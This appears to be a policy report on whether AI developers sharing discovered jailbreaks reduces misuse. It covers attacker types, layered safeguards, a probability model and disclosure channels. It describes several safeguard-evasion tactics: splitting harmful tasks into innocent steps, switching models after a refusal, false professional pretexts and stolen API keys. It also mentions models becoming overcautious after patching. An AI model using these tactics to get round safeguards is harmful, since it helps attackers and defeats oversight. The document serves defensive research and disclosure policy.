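# Whether sharing discovered jailbreaks across AI developers reduces misuse

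## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the argument for sharing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should refuse to give. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop misuse. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate AI systems that read requests, replies or the model's internal signals to detect and block dangerous content), monitoring past use, and banning accounts. Developers concentrate these safeguards on a few subjects where a helpful answer could do great harm, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

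When a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it can patch its own safeguards and keep quiet, or it can also tell its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who test AI safeguards, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers should routinely exchange jailbreak data. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once and allow time for a fix before anything becomes public. Developers already share some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers, but *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors.

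Sharing jailbreaks with rival developers benefits the public only if it reduces total misuse across all models. A patch on a second model does this only if the attackers it stops do not get the same help some other way.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels and forbids it to reveal the murderer. As a precaution, the developer also sets a classifier to block questions about the suspects, although most of those questions are innocent. One reader finds a wording that gets the chatbot to list the suspects in a novel. This is a minor jailbreak, because the developer blocked such lists only as a precaution. Another reader finds a narrow jailbreak, a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the murderer in one novel but fails on every other. A universal jailbreak would work on almost any novel.

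These categories come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the company's Fable 5 model returned after a suspension that followed a reported jailbreak. Anthropic calls the zone where it blocks requests as a precaution a "safety margin". It rates most narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because an attacker usually needs answers to many questions to cause serious harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for repeatedly extracting accurate, harmful information, unlike a one-off case in which a model says something toxic.

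Researchers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers when the jailbreak is used, exceeds three quarters in a given domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a report on a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, looked for attacks that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. A jailbreak that worked on only seven of the eight would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not the stricter one.

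People disagree about whether a given result is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive topics. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help. Companies that exchange reports without first agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak may interpret the same report differently.

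### The layers of safeguards, and their limits

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer put several checks between a request and its answer. The details differ between companies, but the checks come in roughly the same order.

Before anyone sends a request, the developer decides who may use which model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists identity checks, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the tools for doing this. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

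The request then goes to an input classifier. Many honest cybersecurity questions look like hostile ones, so Anthropic has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model.

A request that gets through reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse some requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

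Simple classifiers called probes can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while working out a reply. Probes take little compute to run and can catch a harmful exchange whose wording looks innocent, though a developer generally has to retrain them for each new version of a model. An output classifier reads the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

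The last layer works after the fact. Developers keep logs, search them for patterns that no single exchange reveals, send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and ban accounts or, in severe cases, go to the police. This is slow, but dangerous projects take many steps, and each further request gives the developer another chance to notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries less about a single biological answer getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed.

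Most of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The person running it can leave out the classifiers and remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

Even on hosted models, no developer expects to block every jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* it expresses the same doubt about every other provider. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute's team had jailbroken every model it had tried, but that the work was getting harder. One model took ten minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours.

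Jailbreaks are hard to defend against partly because they are so varied. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a FAR.AI technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak components, most of them from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that look harmless individually, or spread the steps over several accounts.

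A developer could respond by blocking far more requests, but then it would turn away people with good reasons to ask. The Frontier Model Forum describes models that became so cautious after repeated patching that they declined ordinary medical questions. A classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 against one reported technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

So developers settle for trying to keep jailbreaks narrow, or to make universal ones very laborious to find, and to notice quickly when one succeeds. There is evidence that this can work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced nothing that met the eight-question standard. But a good result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol using attacks that do not adapt to a model's replies, but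 Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

### What a developer could share

"Sharing a jailbreak" can mean handing over very different things. The simplest is the exact prompt, which a recipient can run on its own model and block if it works. But blocking it gives little protection, because this mainly stops people who paste the prompt unchanged. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published prompts they tested because they expected developers to have patched the well-known wordings, but thought the underlying mechanism would still work with new wording. The exact prompt is also the easiest thing to abuse if it leaks, because using it takes hardly any skill until the affected developers patch it.

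Sharing a description of the general technique protects more than sharing the original prompt, because the recipient can look for other wordings that rely on the technique, though it has to do that work itself. If the description leaks, a novice may fail to turn it into a working prompt, but a skilled attacker could keep building new prompts from it long after the original has stopped working. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to use. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for ease of obtaining it, and a public one gets the maximum, so a leak can raise a jailbreak's severity even though the model has not changed.

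A developer could also share many variants of the same jailbreak, each worded differently. A recipient with several hundred variants can build its patch on some and test it on the rest to estimate coverage, the share of variants the patch blocks. A single prompt would not show whether the patch stops the technique or only that wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions "jailbreak repositories" among the things its members have exchanged. A leaked repository would be worse than a leaked prompt, because an attacker could try one variant after another until one got past an incomplete patch.

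Developers could also share a finished defence, such as the training data for a classifier. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples that it generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. A rival could train its own classifier on the same examples without seeing the jailbreak behind them, which would suit a company with few security staff. Some defences work on only one model. A probe, for example, reads a particular model's activations and would need retraining for another. If the classifier's training data leaked, an attacker could also train a copy of the classifier and practise against it in private, without risking an account ban.

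Developers can also share information about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to exchange details of possible threat actors and technical indicators of their activity, and to build profiles from them. This information can help even when an attacker changes prompts, so it keeps some value after a jailbreak has gone out of use. It doesn't help against people whom no developer has noticed, and someone using new accounts may go undetected. A leak would warn attackers that developers had spotted them, and it could expose users whom a developer had wrongly suspected.

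*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes that anyone deciding what to release ask whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It describes the danger as especially great when an attack works on many models or when nobody can patch the model centrally. This complicates the case for sharing, because the jailbreaks that work on many models are the ones rival developers most need to know about, but they also do the most damage if they leak.

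### The argument in five premises

The argument for sharing is that when one developer finds a jailbreak and tells others about it, they patch the same weakness in their own models, which prevents some attackers from getting harmful help. This argument holds only if five conditions are met.

1. The jailbreak works on other developers' models. Otherwise the recipients have nothing to fix. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scheme for scoring jailbreaks, makes the number of models and vendors affected one of its three core measures of severity. The premise would be false if jailbreaks that one developer reported seldom drew harmful answers from its rivals' models with all their safeguards running.

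2. Recipients can patch it well enough and soon enough. A patch has to cover the variants as well as the original, and it has to arrive while attackers still want to use the jailbreak. The premise would be false if patches built from shared reports left most variants working, or usually came after attackers had got what they wanted.

3. Blocked attackers do not all move elsewhere. Moving to another model or tool is displacement, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats it as the likely response of an attacker whom one model refuses, while allowing that some will settle for something less severe or make enough noise to get caught. The premise would be false if practically everyone whom the patches stopped got equally useful help from a weaker hosted model, an open-weight model or some other tool.

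4. Blocked attackers do not quickly find replacements. Here the attacker stays with the same model and finds or buys a new jailbreak for it. The premise would be false if attackers usually had another one working within days, at a price they could afford.

5. Sharing does not cause more harm than it prevents. Besides leaks, the worry is about incentives. A developer that expects to receive its rivals' findings may search less hard for its own. One that fears lawsuits may prefer not to keep a record of what it finds, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. The premise would be false if leaks and lost effort led to more misuse than the shared patches stopped.

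Sharing prevents misuse only when the first four premises all hold. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, sharing would prevent about 41% of the misuse that the jailbreak would otherwise have allowed on rival models, before subtracting any harm under the fifth premise. Whether the premises hold also depends on the attacker. Someone who copies prompts from a public forum may have no alternative when a prompt stops working, whereas a skilled team can write its own.

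## Who misuses models, and how to count misuse across developers

Attackers differ in where they get their jailbreaks and how many models they try, and both affect what sharing can achieve. A copier uses someone else's published prompt on whichever model is at hand. A persistent offender moves between models or accounts until they get the particular result they want. An expert team can find jailbreaks that nobody has published. These labels describe what people do on a given occasion, so an intelligence service counts as a copier when it pastes in a prompt from a public forum.

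Most of the evidence about all three comes from threat reports, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe misuse they have found and accounts they have banned. The companies choose striking cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are not typical. The reports also leave out people whom no company has caught. They can therefore show that a kind of behaviour exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

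### Copiers

In January 2025 Google described a "handful" of cases in which people had tried well-known jailbreak prompts on its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. They made little effort and asked for things like basic instructions for making malware. In one case, a state-backed hacking group copied public prompts into Gemini. Fortune (2025), covering the same findings, described a group that tried several public prompts, hoping one would get Gemini to write Python code.

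Google saw all of this on Gemini and had no way of knowing whether the same people then tried again on ChatGPT. The common view that copiers try one model and give up is plausible but remains an assumption.

A jailbreak can also be copied as part of a program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. The program contains a fixed prompt, which includes a passage meant to get past Gemini's safeguards, and sends it to one particular Gemini model. Blocking that prompt would probably disable every installed copy until the program's creators changed it, but few human attackers depend so completely on one prompt and one model.

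Other people buy the results of someone else's skill. Anthropic (2025), an earlier threat report, describes criminal businesses including a shop for stolen payment cards, a supplier of synthetic identities and a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. Other scammers used the bot to write their dating-app messages. Such customers need no jailbreak of their own, and when a developer blocks the service, the operator has to find a way round the block. An unskilled buyer can therefore be as hard to stop as the operator.

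People who copy jailbreaks usually ask for things that do limited damage, but some want to do a great deal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes the finding to Cambridge researchers and adds that the training passes between the group's cells. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Neither account establishes where the jailbreaking techniques came from, but a fighter who learns a jailbreak from an instructor is reusing another person's work and may be stuck when it stops working.

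### Persistent offenders

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform's developer had programmed it to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

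Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from the start, and wrote a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but the same software would work for people who did, and it automates trying a second model.

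Persistent offenders often misuse models without a true jailbreak. A Russian-speaking malware developer described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) asked ChatGPT outright for malicious code, and it refused. The developer then asked for components with legitimate uses, such as code for reading a browser's stored passwords, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the purpose of the work and dividing it among many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

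These attackers also need accounts, which are bought and sold. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes software that automatically signs up for accounts, uses up their free trials and moves on to new ones. Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys for several providers, then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Someone using a stolen key looks like the legitimate customer, so a ban applies to the victim's account and the thief switches to another key.

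OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding attackers who used more than one model. Some attackers divide the work by what each model does well, while others switch models after one refuses. A studio in China that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps divided the work. It used Claude to hold the conversations, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human staff, and an image model to make the profile pictures. The chikungunya platform went to a second model because the first had refused. Only switching after a refusal is displacement, and readers can't tell whether that happened from a threat report that merely lists several models.

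The harm varies widely. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating studio used 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. A single French-speaking activist, working for a month with stolen keys, got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. By contrast, posts from the two Chinese influence campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew little or no attention.

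### Expert teams

The clearest malicious example is Anthropic's account of an unnamed rival AI company that wanted Claude's private reasoning, the working-out that precedes an answer, to train its own model on. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get past the protections. Most failed, and it then used the techniques that worked in a much larger campaign. This was technology theft unrelated to weapons, but an expert team could search for a biological or cyber jailbreak in the same way.

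The best-documented expert teams are the testers at the UK AI Security Institute, at FAR.AI and on the developers' bounty programmes, who work to defend the models. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few criminals can spare that much skilled labour, though a government can.

State hacking groups have the technical skill. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. It also found a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Yet the state-linked groups that Google Threat Intelligence Group caught jailbreaking Gemini in 2026 used a simple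 false story about being a security professional.

Simple methods may still work well enough that these groups don't bother with better ones, or the groups may have better ones that Google has not detected. The evidence cannot show which explanation is right. Shared patches would cause the groups real inconvenience until they caught up if the first is true, but would hardly affect them if the second is.

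An expert team can try every model, and can usually get what it wants in other ways, including by drawing on its own knowledge. The weapons developers whom Anthropic caught already had relevant expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly in place of software engineers and office staff. This limits how much a jailbreak adds to the harm such teams can do, even when that harm could be very large.

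Skill at jailbreaking is also an unreliable guide to how dangerous someone is. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. They now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they get AI to carry out and connect the many steps of an attack. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys and ready-made attack software to do damage that until recently would have taken a team.

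### What a count of blocked prompts leaves out

A developer can easily count the prompts its safeguards block, but a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that more misuse was prevented, because a user who is refused may carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and cartoons on several websites.

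The safeguard worked, but the campaign went ahead anyway. It failed for reasons unrelated to any AI developer. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience. We can't infer anything about the block from the campaign's failure, or the reverse.

An attacker can also be blocked and then succeed on the same model. One Iranian user built spying software with Claude through 16 single-user organisations on free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the direct, openly malicious requests, a rate that would make its safeguards look effective. They worked less well once the user broke the work into small web-development tasks, and the user completed the software, including a keystroke recorder.

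Some misuse looks like legitimate use, so a count of blocked prompts misses it. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled, and hardly any of the roughly 2.4 million messages the studio sent in two weeks would have appeared in such a count. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, that are innocent or harmful depending on who is asking.

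No developer sees what happens on its competitors' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that criminals planned to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular administration tool that the tool's makers did not know about. Based on the style of the code, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it did not believe the model was Gemini. If that is right, even a full record of what Gemini had blocked would not have revealed the plan.

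Even as a measure of effort, the count mostly reflects who automates their prompts. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a single campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. By comparison, a person who asks four careful questions about a pathogen adds almost nothing to the count. The count also rises when a developer widens its safety margin and blocks more innocent people.

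Counting banned groups is better than counting prompts, but it can count the same people twice. In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI worked out from the details Anthropic published that the same actor was behind both. Each company had recorded a success, although the actor had carried on after OpenAI's shutdown.

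Sharing jailbreaks should be judged by its effect on total misuse, which is the harm attackers do with the help they sought, wherever they got it. Estimating total misuse requires counting each attacker's project once, however many prompts and accounts it involved, then finding out whether the attacker got the help anywhere and how much harm it added to what they could have done without it. A developer cannot work this out from its own records. Exchanging information about attackers, as well as about jailbreaks, would at least let developers recognise when they are dealing with the same person.

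### An illustration with four developers

A small calculation shows how the answer depends on the attacker. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose four developers each offer a model, and one of them discovers a jailbreak that also threatens the other three. Let q be the chance that the jailbreak works on a given model. Let r be the chance that the attacker has some other way to get the same help, such as an open-weight model, a different tool or a fresh jailbreak. The attacker fails only if the jailbreak fails on every model tried and there is no other way. If all these chances are independent, then

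chance of success = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

with one factor of (1 − q) for each model the attacker tries.

We assume q is 0.8 for a model without the patch and 0.1 for a model with it. Copiers try one randomly chosen model and rarely have an alternative, so their r is 0.05. Persistent offenders and expert teams try all four models, and r is 0.5 for persistent offenders and 0.95 for expert teams.

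When only the finder has patched, the jailbreak fails on the finder's model 90% of the time and on each of the other three models 20% of the time. The chance that it fails a persistent offender on all four is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0072. Half of these offenders have another way to succeed, so the chance of failure is 0.36% and the chance of success is 99.6%. The other figures follow in the same way.

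| Developers that patch | Copier succeeds | Persistent offender succeeds | Expert team succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finder | 64% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Two | 48% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Three | 31% | 93% | 99% |
| All four | 14.5% | 67% | 97% |

Each developer that joins reduces misuse by copiers by the same amount, about 17 percentage points, because each patched model is one more place where a copier may fail. Even a partial agreement between two companies is therefore worth having.

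The first two developers to join the developer that found the jailbreak lower persistent offenders' success rate by only 7 percentage points combined. The last one lowers it by 26, because someone who tries every model needs only one that is still vulnerable. An agreement that leaves out one capable model therefore loses most of its value for stopping these people.

Patching hardly affects expert teams. Its benefit is proportional to 1 − r, the share of attackers with no alternative. For expert teams r is 0.95, so the benefit is a tenth of what it is for persistent offenders, even though the patches are equally good. Raising it substantially would require removing the alternatives rather than improving the patches.

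Patch quality matters more against some attackers than others. If attempts still succeeded against a patched model 30% of the time instead of 10%, and all four developers patched, copiers would succeed 34% of the time. That is still about half their success rate when only the finder patches well. Persistent offenders would succeed 88% of the time, because they can try all four models and have a good chance with each.

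Each number in the formula reflects premises behind the case for sharing. Before patching, q depends on how often jailbreaks transfer between models; afterwards, it depends on how well and how soon recipients patch. The value of r covers both displacement and replacement. The formula omits leaks and lost incentives. It also treats success as all or nothing, which understates the benefit of the defence if a blocked attacker ends up with a worse model. For example, Anthropic judged that a bird-flu researcher whom its classifiers had restricted to its weakest models got mainly clerical help.

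If the four developers each build their own patch, a wording that gets past one has only a modest chance against the next. The assumption of independence fails if they all install the same shared patch, because its weaknesses are then the same on every model. However, in the extreme case, where a jailbreak beats the shared patch on every model or on none, an attacker gains nothing by trying the other three, and the persistent offender's chance of success falls from 67% to 55%.

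A shared patch becomes a problem when somebody finds a variant that gets past it and posts it. Someone who copies the variant and tries it on a randomly chosen model succeeds every time if all four models share a patch, compared with about 36% of the time if each has its own, mostly by picking the model the variant was made for. A shared patch therefore gives expert teams more reason to look for a way through, since one discovery works on all four models. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing the examples and having each company build its own defence from them.

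### Small harms and catastrophic ones

Suppose 1,000 copiers, 100 persistent offenders and five expert teams all want to use this jailbreak. By the formula, if all four developers patch it instead of only the one that found it, about 500 fewer copiers succeed, along with 32 fewer persistent offenders and, on average, a sixth of an expert team. If each copier, offender and team counts equally, 94% of the benefit comes from stopping copiers.

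Counting attackers is a poor way to measure misuse, so one might weight each attacker by the harm they would do. If an expert team's success is a thousand times as bad as a copier's, stopping copiers still accounts for more of the benefit than stopping expert teams. If it is ten thousand times as bad, the benefit from stopping the sixth of a team is about three times the benefit from stopping all 500 copiers. Nobody knows the true ratio to within a factor of ten. A single total would depend mostly on the ratio its author picked, which is a good reason to count frequent harms of limited size separately from rare catastrophes.

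The two also need different kinds of evidence. Frauds are numerous enough to count. OpenAI banned the accounts behind one romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that it thought was defrauding hundreds of people a month. That estimate relied on the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not confirm their figures. If sharing made such schemes harder to run, the number of victims should fall measurably.

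Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether sharing jailbreaks reduces misuse. Anthropic published five cases of research that could support biological weapons, but said it did not regard them as evidence of an imminent threat to which Claude was contributing. We would expect a year without a biological attack whether or not developers shared jailbreaks. The best available evidence for catastrophes is indirect: how many models a dangerous jailbreak works on, how long it keeps working, and what an attacker would have to do next.

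It also helps to count misuse separately for each area of harm. Gleave explains that FAR.AI tests each area separately because the people who write ransomware are rarely the people who build bombs. A shared patch that stops one group may have no effect on the other, and a combined count would hide that difference.

However, copiers and expert teams each belong in both accounts, the one for small harms and the one for catastrophes. Boko Haram's fighters have shown no sign of being able to find new jailbreaks, but some former members would use a chemical weapon if they had one. An attacker with little skill and very bad intentions has the copier's odds in the table, and sharing helps defenders most against copiers.

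## What developers share today and why they hold back

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement that lets them exchange jailbreaks. Outside researchers also find jailbreaks, but they have much less reliable ways of passing them on.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may exchange: vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as who is attacking and how; and "capabilities of concern", meaning dangerous things that a model turns out to be able to do. Lawyers and technical experts from the member firms spent about a year working out what competitors could tell each other. During that year, the Forum tried a few private briefings and helped notify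 researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had written up.

The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak can keep quiet about it. It also covers only risks to national security and public safety, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that only helped people write romance scams would presumably fall outside it. The agreement therefore does little about the frequent, limited harms that people who copy jailbreaks mostly cause, unless the same jailbreak also works for requests about weapons or hacking.

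Members may use what they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These include improving their safeguards and generating synthetic training data to close a known gap.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are biology and cyber questions that could serve good or bad ends. In May the Forum said the shared information had also led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

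Neither update gives any figures. They omit how many jailbreaks the members exchanged, how many firms contributed, how long the recipients took to fix anything, and whether misuse fell. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which had entries up to the end of July 2026, listed no later report on the results. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it is hard to see how knowing the number exchanged or the median time to a fix would help an attacker. Outsiders currently have only the Forum's word that the sharing works, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much its members use the channel.

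Several important developers are not members of the Forum, and their absence matters most for stopping persistent offenders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies for handling severe risks. Six of them are not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members either.

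Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google had been a party to the agreement for more than a year by then.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring what it could share with governments. It has not said which companies it will invite. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans by those three Forum members for a new, separate safety standards body, without government oversight, that would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

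### How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from four companies to help with biological weapons. Publishing it would be dangerous, because anyone could use it until all four companies had patched their models. Telling the companies privately is the responsible choice, but it is difficult.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, get accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades their submissions against criteria they can't see. Some programmes are open for only a month or two and cover one product or kind of attack.

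The confidentiality terms have no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's terms make "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" confidential. Neither set of terms clearly permits a participant to warn a second developer, so someone who submits a jailbreak to Anthropic first may be breaking a contract by telling OpenAI about it. Anthropic could pass the jailbreak on through the Forum, but outsiders don't know whether it would, and SpaceXAI would still not be told.

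Some confidentiality is necessary while a jailbreak still works. Software companies traditionally handled security flaws with an embargo. The researcher didn't publish the flaw for a few months while the company fixed it, but could privately warn anyone else affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like AI companies to adopt similar terms that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

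Anthropic already does something like this for cyberattacks. Its newer programme for Fable 5, on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly allowed to report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme doesn't pay, so researchers still have to choose between being paid and being free to warn others.

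Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the underlying weakness, a company that can't fix a flaw quickly can still watch for people using it, but only if someone reports it. Google instead refers people to the feedback buttons in its products and a form for reporting unlawful content, neither of which has anywhere to describe how a jailbreak works.

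SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks the usual terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for ordinary software flaws in good faith, but it's unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks when a company's reporting programme excludes them. Well-connected organisations have an easier time but still face obstacles. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and knows people at others. These developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee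 that they'll act.

The proposed clearinghouse would replace these separate arrangements with one. It would accept reports all year, check who the reporters were, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer at once, along with the relevant government bodies. Researchers could collect a bounty jointly funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its models, which is information missing from the Forum's updates.

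The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated fixes for software flaws between companies since 1988. In July 2026 the academic FLARE-AI team released an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, so part of a similar system for AI already exists. But developers are free to ignore the reports, as SpaceXAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's email.

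### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known case of one developer finding a jailbreak in another's model began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also mentions researchers at several other companies.

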